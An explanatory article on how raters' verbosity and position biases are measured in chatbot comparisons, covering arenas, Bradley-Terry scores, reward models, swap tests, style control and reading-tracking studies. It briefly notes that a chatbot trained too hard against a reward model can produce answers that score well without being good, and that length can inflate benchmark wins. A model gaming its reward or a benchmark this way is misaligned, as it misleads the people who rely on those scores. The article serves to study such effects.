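# Verbosity and position biases in human judgements of chatbot answers

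## How people compare chatbot answers and what the comparisons are used for

Verbosity bias and position bias are errors that people can make when they judge which of two chatbot answers is better. A person with a verbosity bias prefers extra words that add nothing of value. A person with a position bias prefers an answer because it is on the left or right of the screen, or because it comes first or second in reading order. The people who judge are called raters, and they may be paid annotators, participants in a study or members of the public who vote on a website. Companies and researchers use raters' judgements to rank chatbots and to train new ones, so a bias among raters may change what chatbots write for everyone else.

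### One comparison from start to finish

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, has collected such votes since April 2023. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in detail. A visitor types any prompt, such as "How do I replace a light switch?" The site picks two chatbots, sends them the prompt and shows their answers side by side without naming either. The visitor can vote for the better one, choose "tie" or "both are bad", or continue chatting with both before deciding. The chatbots' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes from people who already know the names do not count towards the rankings.

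Chiang and colleagues had visitors compare pairs of answers instead of marking each answer out of ten, because they thought it difficult to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. One visitor might give a seven to an answer that another would give a five. Comparing pairs also reveals small differences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that when paid annotators had given two answers the same mark for helpfulness, they still consistently preferred one of them in slightly under half of the cases.

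Raters are given different sets of options for comparing answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how companies train chatbots with human judgements, shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no middle, so raters can't choose a tie. Wang and colleagues gave their raters six levels of preference, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, plus an option to reject both. They deliberately left out ties so that raters would take a side and look harder at minor differences. A forced choice may also increase bias, because a rater who finds two answers equally good must still pick one, and could do so because of something as minor as its position on the screen.

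### Who does the comparing

Raters make these judgements in three settings: paid annotation, controlled studies and arenas.

Paid professional workforces supply the data for the most popular language models, according to a September 2026 revision of Lambert's text. An early and influential case appears in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. OpenAI engaged about 40 contractors, screened them with a test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. To speed up the work, it gave each contractor between four and nine answers to rank at a time, so each ranking contained between six and 36 pairs. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they had to infer what the user wanted, and OpenAI acknowledges in the paper that they may sometimes have got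 it wrong.

In a controlled study, researchers choose the prompts, answers and raters, and decide what each rater sees, so they can change one factor while holding most others fixed. This control also keeps the number of prompts and votes small. For example, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 questions and gathered about 3,000 expert votes on chatbots' answers.

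An arena is a public website where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed chatbots. Visitors ask their own questions and are not paid. By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had received around 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users. No one tells visitors what to value, and the two answers can differ in accuracy, tone, layout and length all at once. The site's operators, who called it LMArena for a time, presented anonymous voting as one of the features that reduce bias. Hiding the names guards against brand loyalty but not against bias from length or position, since visitors can still see both.

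A language model can also replace the human rater. Zheng and colleagues studied these LLM judges by giving a model the question and both answers and asking it to pick the better one or declare a tie. LLM judges are cheap and fast, and much of the field's vocabulary for verbosity and position bias comes from research on them. Their biases are a useful comparison for those of human raters, but they are not evidence of how people judge answers.

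### From choices to scores

A pile of separate choices is not yet a ranking. The usual way to turn one into the other is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a score and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one beats the other:

P(A preferred) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here s_A and s_B are the two scores, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If chatbot A has a score of 1.5 and chatbot B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will prefer A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. Only the difference matters, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction. Equal scores give each chatbot an even chance. In practice, the analyst starts with the votes and finds the scores that make them most probable. If A won 73 of 100 comparisons with B, the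 best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1.

The formula doesn't account for why raters vote as they do. If raters like B's long answers only for their length, and this raises B's score by half a point, the difference between the scores shrinks to 0.5 and A's predicted share of wins falls from 73 to 62 per cent. The votes alone would look the same if B had gained the half point by being more accurate. Analysts can add terms to the formula for other features of the answers, as Arena does in what it calls style control.

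### From scores to a trained chatbot

Training a chatbot takes far more judgements than people can supply, so companies first train a reward model to predict them. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. It is trained on pairs in which a rater chose one answer and rejected the other. For each pair, the penalty is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is the model's score for an answer. This is the same Bradley-Terry formula that the arena uses, but it scores single answers instead of whole chatbots. If the chosen answer scores one point above the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.31. If it scores one point below, the penalty is about 1.31, and training adjusts the scores to reduce it. Developers often discard the strength of the preference. Lambert notes that even ratings on an eight-point scale are commonly reduced to which answer won. *Statistical Foundations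 of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes Bradley-Terry as the common model for this kind of data.

The reward model then takes the place of the raters. The chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For InstructGPT, OpenAI added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, since a chatbot trained too heavily to maximise the score can produce answers that score well without being good. OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, and the last stage used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. In that stage, the chatbot therefore learns from the reward model's estimate of what raters like. If raters favoured long answers, for good reasons or bad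 ones, the reward model can pass that preference on to the chatbot.

### Why length is harder to study than position

Position bias is easier to study than verbosity bias because researchers can choose where each answer appears. If they assign the sides at random, the answers on the left will on average be as good as those on the right. If the left-hand answer then wins 55 per cent of many thousands of votes, the excess suggests position bias rather than a difference in quality.

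If the order of answers isn't random, a difference in win rates between the first and second positions is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues found that the second answer won somewhat more often than the first in their data. They suggested that stronger chatbots might have produced more of the second answers, in which case the raters were right to prefer them. Alternatively, the answer raters read last might have left a stronger impression, which would be a position bias. Randomizing the order of each pair would have removed the first possibility.

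A coin toss cannot do the same for length, because an answer's length depends partly on what it contains. Suppose a chatbot answers the question about the light switch this way: "Unscrew the old switch, note which wire goes to which terminal, move the wires to the new switch, and screw it into place." This leaves out an important safety step. One longer version supplies it by opening with: "Before you touch anything, turn off the circuit at the breaker and check with a voltage tester that the wires are dead." Another longer version only repeats the original instructions at the end: "In other words, take out the old switch, connect the same wires to the new one, and fasten it to the wall." Each addition is 22 words long, so the two longer answers have the same word count even though only one adds useful information.

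A rater who prefers the version that mentions the breaker to the short answer is not biased, because the extra sentence may save somebody from an electric shock. Ignoring it to seem immune to length would be bad judgement. A rater who prefers the version that repeats itself has a verbosity bias, at least if the repetition helps nobody. Both choices are recorded as wins for the longer answer. The neutral term for longer answers winning more often, for whatever reason, is "length association".

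Wang and colleagues draw the same line in the guidelines they gave their paid raters. They count an incomplete answer as less correct than a complete one, which favours the version with the breaker. They also tell raters to penalise unnecessary verbosity and to prefer the shorter of two answers that are otherwise tied, which counts against the repetition. They rank correctness above clarity, so a missing step should weigh more than a few wasted words. But the line can blur, as it does in their example of a question about photosynthesis and light. One model answer runs to several paragraphs, and another gives much the same information in three short ones. They rate the longer answer slightly better, citing its style, its formatting and some additional facts. Whether those facts are useful or clutter depends on what the person asking wanted to know.

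Researchers have not used the term "verbosity bias" consistently. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that judge speech, defines it as a preference for longer responses when content is otherwise equal, which is close to the meaning used here. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compares human and LLM evaluators across languages, uses the term for the share of comparisons that the longer answer won, which is a length association. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) tests whether an LLM judge agrees with people as often when they chose the shorter answer as when they chose the longer one. This is a sensible test of an LLM judge, but it treats the human choice as the standard and so cannot reveal a bias in the humans.

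The share of comparisons won by longer answers does not by itself show whether raters have a verbosity bias. Suppose the longer answer wins 60 of 100 comparisons. In 20 of the pairs, the longer answer may have contained a step that the shorter one lacked, and the raters may have chosen it every time and split the other 80 pairs evenly. That would give 60 wins with no verbosity bias. The total would be the same if every longer answer added only padding and the padding swayed the raters 60 times. An even split does not rule out bias either. If 20 of the longer answers lost because they contained serious errors, the longer answer could still win 50 of the remaining 80 pairs on padding alone, for a final count of 50 to 50.

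To tell useful length from padding, someone has to check what the extra words add. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built test pairs of both kinds for LLM judges. In 50 pairs, filler made one answer about 2.8 times as long as the other, so a fair judge should call a tie. In another 25, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, so a fair judge should prefer the longer. The same design would suit human raters, but it relies on the researcher's judgement that the filler adds nothing for the reader. An experiment on position needs no such judgement.

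## How a length or position bias is measured

The simplest measure of a length preference is the share of pairs that the longer answer won, which requires only the votes and word counts. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena for chatbots that AI agents had trained, in which the longer answer won 72 per cent of the votes that named a winner. This association may reflect useful content as well as padding.

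The share can also be high because stronger chatbots write longer answers. Suppose a strong chatbot usually writes 400 words and a weak one 200, and visitors prefer the strong one in 75 per cent of comparisons because it makes fewer mistakes. The longer answer will then win about 75 per cent of the time even if nobody cares about length. The share also counts every pair equally, whether the answers have 200 and 205 words or 200 and 800. A graph of win rates against the length difference would show whether longer answers win more often when the gap is larger, but it still wouldn't separate the effect of length from that of quality.

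### Wins for the first answer

For position, the equivalent measure is the share of comparisons that the first answer won. Even when the order is random and raters have no position bias, chance moves this share a little above or below 50 per cent. The standard error gives the typical size of that variation:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of an observed share p over n comparisons is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the first answer wins 540 of 1,000 comparisons, p is 0.54 and the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, which gives 54 per cent plus or minus about 3 points. An even split lies just outside that range, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

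Smaller biases take far more votes to detect. Researchers usually plan a study so that it has an 80 per cent chance of finding a bias of a given size (its power), while accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The number of comparisons they need is roughly:

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. A study needs about 1,200 votes to detect a true share of 54 per cent and about 19,600 to detect 51 per cent, because a bias a quarter of the size takes 16 times as many votes. With 3,000 votes, about the number that Zheng and colleagues collected from experts, a study could reliably detect a share of 52.6 per cent or more but could easily miss a smaller one.

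Large arenas have enough votes to detect very small effects. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. The first answer's share of wins was 49.94 per cent, and with that many votes the margin of error is about a quarter of a percentage point.

These calculations assume that the votes are independent, which they may not be if the same people vote many times. Suppose 20 raters cast 50 votes each, and any two votes by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05. The variance is then 3.45 times (1 + 49 × 0.05) as large as for independent votes. The margin of error around 54 per cent grows from about 3 points to nearly 6, so the result no longer rules out an even split. Zilinskas and colleagues could not check for this in the Compar:IA data, which have no user identifiers.

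Even a precise share is only an average. If half the raters favour the left and the other half favour the right equally strongly, the overall share will be 50 per cent although every rater is biased. Easy comparisons can also make the bias look smaller. Suppose one answer is clearly better in 60 per cent of pairs, and raters choose it wherever it appears. If the first answer wins 54 per cent overall, it must have won 60 per cent of the remaining close pairs.

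### The swap test

In a swap test, a rater judges the same two answers twice, once in each order. A rater who picks the same answer both times is consistent. A rater who picks whichever answer comes first both times, or whichever comes second both times, has chosen a different answer each time. The table gives the average results for four imaginary raters over 100 pairs.

| Rater | First both times | Second both times | Same answer both times |
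|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Ignores the answers and picks the first 70% of the time | 49 | 9 | 42 |
| Recognises the better answer in 80 pairs and guesses in 20 | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| Recognises the better answer in 80 pairs and picks the first in 20 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

When each pair is shown twice with the order swapped, a rater who picks at random has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of picking the first answer both times and the same chance of picking the second both times. This rater is therefore inconsistent, picking the same position twice, in half of all pairs without having any position bias. A rater who picks the first answer 70 per cent of the time is inconsistent in 58 pairs out of 100, which is not much more than 50. But those 58 pairs split 49 to 9 in favour of the first position, while the random rater's split evenly. A lopsided split points to position bias, which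 inconsistency alone does not, because it may come from guessing.

Suppose a careful rater judges each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time, and finds 20 pairs too close to call. If the rater guesses on these, about ten will get inconsistent verdicts, with the answer shown first chosen both times in about five and the answer shown second chosen both times in the rest. If the same rater settles close calls by taking the answer shown first, all 20 verdicts will be inconsistent in favour of the first position.

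The size of the bias is half the difference between the first two columns, which is how far the first answer's share of the choices exceeds 50 per cent. For the rater who ignores the answers, this is (49 − 9) / 2 = 20 percentage points, which added to 50 gives the 70 per cent in the table. To check whether chance could explain an uneven split, a researcher can set aside the consistent pairs and treat each inconsistent pair as a coin toss. If 30 pairs are first-first and 15 are second-second, a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4 per cent of the time.

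Swapping also reduces noise, because each answer appears once in each position and differences in quality cancel out. Suppose raters judge 1,000 pairs in both orders, choose a different answer after the swap in a tenth of them, and have no position bias. The standard error of the first answer's share of votes is then about 0.5 percentage points, compared with about 1.1 for 2,000 votes on 2,000 different pairs.

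People who see a pair of answers in both orders may remember it and repeat their earlier choice to seem consistent. To avoid this, researchers can leave a long gap between the two showings or give each order to different raters. With different raters, some of the inconsistency will reflect ordinary disagreement, but this should not favour the first position over the second. An LLM judge that starts afresh each time has no memory of the pair, so researchers routinely swap the order for LLM judges. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, had LLM judges compare answers to 500 prompts in both orders, for 1,000 judgements per chatbot.

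Researchers who use LLM judges often record a draw if the judge prefers a different answer when the order is swapped, as *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* does. This stops a fixed preference for one position from deciding the result, but it combines cases where the judge chose the first position twice with cases where it chose the second twice, so the draws no longer show whether the judge was biased or guessing. The paper's formal definition of position bias distinguishes bias from guessing. If P(y₀, y₁) is the probability of preferring y₀ when it comes first, an unbiased judge satisfies P(y₀, y₁) = 1 − P(y₁, y₀). A rater who picks at random meets this condition because both sides equal 0.5.

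### Estimating both effects with a regression

A regression can estimate the effects of position and length together. The analyst adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred) = σ(s_A − s_B + a + g × d)

Here A is the answer that appears first, s_A and s_B are the chatbots' scores, and d is the difference in length between A and B. The number a is the position effect, and g is the length effect. If a is 0.16, the first of two evenly matched answers of equal length wins σ(0.16), or 54 per cent, of comparisons. If g is positive, the longer answer's chances rise with the difference in length.

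The regression can separate the effect of length from the chatbots' scores only if the length difference between them varies. Suppose a strong chatbot usually writes 400 words and a weak one usually writes 200. If the strong one sometimes writes 150 words when the weak one writes 300, the analyst can check whether the strong one wins less often in those comparisons. If the difference were always 200 words and the data included no other chatbots, a higher score for the strong chatbot and a larger length effect would explain the votes equally well.

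Even with plenty of variation, the length effect g does not isolate verbosity bias, because each score describes a chatbot's average strength, not the quality of a particular answer. When a chatbot warns the user to turn off the circuit breaker, that answer is both longer and better than its usual ones, and the regression may attribute the improvement to length. So g still measures an association between length and human preference, although it no longer includes the average differences between chatbots.

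### From summaries to style control

Researchers used this kind of correction before chatbot arenas existed. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and had people compare the results with summaries by the posts' own writers. The models had learned to write longer summaries, so length might have accounted for much of their success. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted people's preferences from which system had written each summary and the logarithm of the ratio between the two lengths. They then set the logarithm to zero to predict the preference between summaries of equal length. The preference for their models fell by about 5 per cent, but people would still have chosen the largest model's summaries about 65 per cent of the time. They did not treat the whole drop as bias, because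 a longer summary can cover more of the post and some readers may want that.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares models trained on human feedback with models trained on AI feedback, uses a similar correction. It warns that the method works only if the regression correctly captures how length relates to preference. This is hardest to ensure when one system nearly always writes more than the other. Few pairs are then close to equal in length, so the prediction for equal lengths depends heavily on the shape of the curve the analyst assumed.

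Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied a regression to an LLM judge's choices. In AlpacaEval, an automatic test, a chatbot answers 805 instructions and a GPT-4 model compares each answer with a fixed baseline chatbot's. Developers could raise a chatbot's score just by asking it to write more. One version of GPT-4 won 22.9 per cent of comparisons when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise, and 64.3 per cent when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

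Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if the chatbot's answers were as long as the baseline's. Their regression has one term for the two chatbots, one for the difficulty of each instruction and one for length:

g × tanh((length_A − length_B) / SD)

SD is the standard deviation of the length differences, a measure of how much they vary. The function tanh levels off as its input grows. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.96 and three give nearly 1. The formula thus assumes that each extra word matters less as the gap widens. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues removed the length term and recalculated the win rates. The GPT-4 model's win rate now ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent across the instructions about length.

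Dubois and colleagues also tried a simpler correction, which averages the chatbot's win rate on pairs where its answer was longer than the baseline's and its win rate on pairs where its answer was shorter. This average becomes unreliable when one group contains few pairs, and a developer could exploit that. They raised GPT-4's score on this measure by 40.8 points by cutting its weaker answers to a few characters, compared with 8.5 points on the final version of their regression.

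The length-controlled ranking also correlated more strongly with Chatbot Arena's ranking, at 0.98 instead of 0.94. This suggests that the correction made the LLM judge's results more like those of human voters. The comparison cannot show whether the voters were biased, because it takes their votes as the standard. Dubois and colleagues thought the arena probably still contained biases, since internet users may focus on surface features.

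A few months later, the arena's operators applied the method to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds four features to the Bradley-Terry fit: the length of each answer in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For length, LMSYS divided the difference by the sum:

d = (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

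The formula gives about 0.02 when 20 tokens are added to an answer of 500, and 0.33 when they are added to an answer of 20, doubling its length. LMSYS then normalised the values to compare the effects of different features. It estimated one length effect for all the chatbots, whereas Dubois and colleagues estimated a separate one for each. The resulting scores rank the chatbots as if their answers did not differ in the four features. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

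LMSYS acknowledged that style control cannot rule out other explanations for the length effect. For example, a chatbot that works through a problem step by step may write more and also reach a better answer. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that in such cases, controlling for length can remove useful information about quality along with any bias. The formulas that LMSYS, Zilinskas and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues published have no position term, so they cannot estimate position bias.

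### What the size of a coefficient means

The length effect g is easier to understand as a win rate. If two chatbots are evenly matched, their scores cancel out. An answer that is one standard deviation longer than the other, with no other difference, then has a σ(g) chance of winning. LMSYS's estimate of 0.249 gives 56 per cent, and an estimate of about 0.08 by Zilinskas and colleagues gives 52 per cent.

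Zilinskas and colleagues report an 8.3 per cent increase in the odds, which are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. For an even pair, the odds rise from 1 to 1.083, so the chance of winning rises by only 2 percentage points. The same increase in odds changes the chance of winning even less when one chatbot is much stronger. For example, a coefficient of 0.249 raises a 50 per cent chance of winning to 56 per cent, but a 95 per cent chance only to 96.

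LMSYS standardised the relative difference in length, while Zilinskas and colleagues standardised the difference in tokens, and no single factor converts one scale into the other. The results therefore don't show that length matters three times as much to LMSYS's voters as to the French ones. The table shows where two pairs of answers would fall on each scale if one standard deviation were 0.3 on the relative scale and 500 tokens on the other.

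| Lengths in tokens | Relative difference, in standard deviations | Token difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 200 and 100 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 2,000 and 1,500 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The pair of short answers has the larger relative gap in length but the smaller gap in tokens. A coefficient therefore describes a different pattern of preferences on each scale.

A coefficient also depends on which other features the regression includes. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the two features share some of their association with winning. LMSYS's coefficient for lists was 0.111 without length in the regression and 0.031 with it. Zilinskas and colleagues estimated their length effect alongside measures of vocabulary, readability and sentence structure that LMSYS did not use, which is another reason not to compare the two length estimates.

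Huang and colleagues used LMSYS's relative difference and the same kinds of features, but they had far fewer votes and standardised over those votes, so one standard deviation may represent a different gap in length than it does for LMSYS. In the round where longer answers won 72 per cent of the time, the length coefficient was 0.169, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.036 to 0.370. Despite the high raw share, the effect of length could not be distinguished from zero in a regression that also accounted for formatting and the strength of each chatbot.

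### Comparing a judge's errors with human choices

*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* reduces its comparison between LLM judges and people to a single number:

V = P(judge disagrees | people chose the shorter answer) − P(judge disagrees | people chose the longer answer)

If a judge disagrees with people in 45 per cent of the pairs where they chose the shorter answer and in 12 per cent of the pairs where they chose the longer one, V is 0.33. A positive value means the judge favours longer answers more than people do, and a negative value means it favours shorter answers more than they do. On a public dataset of human choices between conversations, V was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for the older GPT-3.5. These 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest.

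Researchers who study gender or race bias often ask whether a system treats two groups equally, but the paper argues that a judge should take verbosity into account. A judge that correctly prefers complete answers will pick the longer one more often than not. This does not count as bias under V if people made the same choices, whereas it would if we only counted wins for longer answers.

For the same reason, V cannot detect a bias in the people. Suppose the longer answer is better in 100 pairs and the shorter answer is better in another 100. People choose correctly in the first group, but padding sways them to choose the longer answer in 30 pairs of the second. In total, they choose the longer answer 130 times and the shorter one 70 times. A judge that copies them exactly never disagrees with them, so its V is zero and it appears unbiased. A judge that is always right disagrees with them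 in 30 of the 130 pairs where they chose the longer answer and in none of the other 70. Its V is −0.23, so it appears biased towards short answers.

The paper accepts this limitation because it aimed to test whether an LLM judge could stand in for human raters, whatever their preferences. It also notes that V ignores how much the answers differ in length. A judge could behave differently when one answer is slightly longer than when it is much longer, and the two patterns could cancel out in V. The paper therefore recommends also showing how agreement changes with length.

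Researchers could use the same formula for human raters if they had a better standard than the raters' own choices. Stiennon and colleagues came close to having one. They asked people to edit summaries to improve them, then asked others to choose between the original and the edited version. Raters preferred the edited version 88.6 per cent of the time when the edit made the summary longer, but only 76.2 per cent when it made it shorter. If every edit was an improvement, raters were wrong 11.4 per cent of the time in the first case and 23.8 per cent in the second, which gives a V of about 0.12. The difference could reflect a bias towards length. But edits that added missing information may also have been larger improvements than edits that trimmed a few words, and so easier to recognise.

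## What raters read: eye-tracking and mouse-tracking studies

A vote shows which answer a rater chose but not how much of each answer the rater read. Someone who votes for the longer answer may have read every sentence carefully, or may have read the first paragraph and judged the rest by its length. Researchers have recently begun to use eye trackers, webcams and computer mice to record where raters look while comparing answers.

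### Skipped endings

For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) paid 300 people online to compare ten pairs of chatbot answers each. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. The resulting dataset, PreferRead, records their choices and how they read. The screen showed the prompt and both answers as blurred text, and only a small area around the mouse pointer came into focus, so the pointer's path shows roughly which words a rater read and for how long. The researchers left out pauses shorter than 160 milliseconds, when the pointer was probably just passing over a word, and pauses longer than four seconds, when the rater had probably stopped reading.

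Psychologists developed this technique as a cheap substitute for eye tracking. *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025), which also uses it, cites evidence that the technique's measures correlate strongly with those from eye trackers. Psychologists had mostly used it for passages of one or two sentences, whereas the answers in PreferRead averaged about 136 words.

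Raters paused on 55 per cent of the words in the answers and 59 per cent of those in the prompts. Some gaps are normal, because readers barely stop at words like "a" and "the". Raters skipped few words near the beginning of an answer and progressively more towards the end, especially in answers they went on to reject. On average, they skipped 21.71 words of the rejected answer and 15.63 of the chosen one. The paper does not define "skipped", but it probably means something stricter than "not paused on", because the 55 per cent figure implies that raters did not pause on about 60 words of a typical answer.

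De Langis and colleagues conclude that raters often decide partway through an answer and then stop reading, which would explain why they skipped more of the answers they rejected. However, some endings may also be less worth reading. One answer in the dataset, about flavourings for beef patties, ends with a hope that it has helped and an offer of more recipes, which a rater could skip without missing anything.

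*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar focus on beginnings without blurring any text. Fifty-nine crowd workers asked chatbots questions about topics they chose, such as a person or event on Wikipedia. A program used each worker's webcam to estimate, about ten times a second, which character they were looking at. It also logged mouse activity. The dataset, IFLLM, includes 695 side-by-side comparisons of two answers.

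On average, the workers soon reached the end of a short answer and went back over it, while in longer answers they spent more of their time on the early part and advanced more slowly. Individuals varied widely. Some read steadily to the end, some turned back partway, and some barely read the answer at all.

### Returning to the chosen answer

Raters in PreferRead re-read something in 54 per cent of comparisons. They re-read the answer they chose in 38.4 per cent of cases, compared with 25.4 per cent for the answer they rejected and 26.1 per cent for the prompt. Among those who re-read anything, 74 per cent finished on the answer they chose. De Langis and colleagues suggest that this was a final check before voting. If so, many raters re-read to confirm their choice, and fewer did so to reconsider the other answer.

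Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other about a pair, but raters who went back and forth between the two answers or read more slowly disagreed more often. A hard choice could cause both the hesitation and the disagreement, so the result does not mean that going back and forth makes a judgement worse.

Raters who agreed had read 58 per cent of the words on average, and raters who disagreed had read 57 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming need not harm the quality of the judgements. But two raters can agree and both be wrong, for example if an answer ends with a serious error and both stop reading before they reach it.

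### Reading the left and right answers

PreferRead placed the two answers at random, so it also tests for position bias. Raters showed no tendency to choose the first or the second answer (p = 0.593). The test statistic implies that the first answer's share was within about half a percentage point of 50%, if the test used all of the roughly 2,940 judgements left after the researchers removed those with almost no reading. The margin of error is about two percentage points, allowing for some correlation between votes by the same rater. The study therefore makes a large average bias unlikely, but it could have missed a bias of one or two percentage points.

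Many of the choices were also close, so a position bias could more easily affect them. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.25. If raters choose each side equally often, this means two of them pick the same answer about 62 per cent of the time.

In IFLLM, the side of the screen affected how people read. Workers concentrated on the opening words of the right answer, but in the left answer they looked more at the end of the first line and the beginnings of the next few. They also moved through the left answer faster. Chang and colleagues assigned chatbots to the two sides at random, so differences in chatbot quality are unlikely to explain these results. Reading order might explain part of them, though. The analysis rescales each session to run from 0 to 1, and someone who reads the left answer first will be further through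 it at most moments than someone who starts with the right, even if both read at the same speed.

Raters can read the two sides differently without choosing one side more often. A rater may need only a few seconds to see that the left answer is good and much longer to work out what is wrong with the right one. A rater may also read the right answer slowly because it comes second and they have to compare each claim with the first answer.

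IFLLM found one strong preference for later answers, in a separate part of the study where workers saw one answer at a time and said whether they preferred it to the previous one. They preferred the current answer 70 per cent of the time. This is not a clean test of order, because the two answers responded to different questions and the later question was often a follow-up to the earlier one. The worker may have learned to ask better questions, or the newest answer may have been the most relevant to what the worker wanted to know at that point.

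### Predicting a choice from how someone reads

If raters read an answer differently when they like it, a model should be able to predict their choice from how they read. Chang and colleagues tested this by training models on four-fifths of the 695 comparisons and using them to predict the choices in the remaining fifth, repeating the process until they had tested every comparison. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

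| Model | Information it used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a language model | Text of the question and answers | 55.5% |
| ModernBERT | Text and selected features | 59.0% |
| Random forest | All features | 60.7% |
| Random forest | 50 selected features | 64.2% |
| Random forest | Selected features without gaze | 62.7% |
| Random forest | Selected features without mouse | 60.9% |

A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs here included the time a worker spent on each answer, how far into the answer the worker read, and simple properties of the text, such as length. The paper's main result is that accuracy rose from 55 to 64 per cent, or about 60 more correct predictions out of 695. The text-only predictions were barely better than chance, probably because all the chatbots were good and the workers knew little about the topics.

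The rise of nine percentage points overstates what the reading signals contributed. First, the two models differ in type as well as in the information they received, and the paper does not report a random forest that used only the text. When ModernBERT received the extra features, its accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, which is within the uncertainty of the estimates. Second, Chang and colleagues picked the 50 best features using all 695 comparisons, including those on which they then tested the model. They may have picked some features that fit those votes only by chance. Without this selection, the random forest's accuracy was 60.7 per cent.

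The mouse signals may also be weaker in ordinary use. The instructions encouraged workers to move the mouse to where they were looking, which most people don't do when they chat. In long answers, the mouse and the eyes moved together partly because workers had to put the pointer in the text box to scroll. In short answers, the two were weakly correlated, and the random forest relied more on gaze.

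Even so, the reading features counted for more in the random forest than the lengths of the answers. The model was more likely to predict a preference for the right-hand answer if the worker had read further into it, up to a point. This fits the pattern in PreferRead, where raters skipped less of the answer they chose. But it doesn't show that reading further made people prefer an answer, since they may have read further because they already liked it. Some of the features also covered the time when workers were marking their preference, by which point they had presumably decided.

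### More time per word on the rejected answer

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used a dedicated eye tracker in a laboratory and found an apparently opposite result. Their 24 participants, who all held at least a master's degree, spent more time per word on the rejected answers. They read two answers to each prompt, one after the other, rated each, and then chose the one they preferred. The answers were short, averaging about 58 words, and came from a public dataset. For each prompt, the researchers picked the two answers that contrasted most.

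Participants spent more total time per word on rejected answers than on chosen ones. Their first look at each word was longer, and they made more separate looks. The differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and between a fifth and a quarter for pairs on which participants agreed unanimously.

An answer can receive more time per word but less time in total. In this dataset, the chosen answers were longer than the rejected ones. If a participant spends 28 seconds on a chosen answer of 70 words and 20 seconds on a rejected answer of 40 words, the chosen answer gets more time in total but only 0.4 seconds per word, compared with 0.5 for the rejected one. The result therefore does not contradict PreferRead, which measured how much of each answer people skipped and whether they returned to it.

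It also doesn't show that the participants disliked the text they spent longer reading. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took the labels "chosen" and "rejected" from the original dataset, so a participant may have preferred the answer that the analysis counts as rejected. The wording of the answers may also explain part of the difference. When the researchers ran the same texts through a model that predicts eye movements from text alone, it also predicted longer reading times and longer first looks for the rejected answers, even though it does not evaluate which answer is better. Clumsy or confusing sentences take longer to read, and they are also a good reason to reject an answer.

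A long look can mean interest, confusion or suspicion. In PreferRead's example about beef patties, the chosen answer includes the claim that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon". The rater focused on that odd phrase, which is unlikely to have made the answer more helpful.

### Whether attention causes preference

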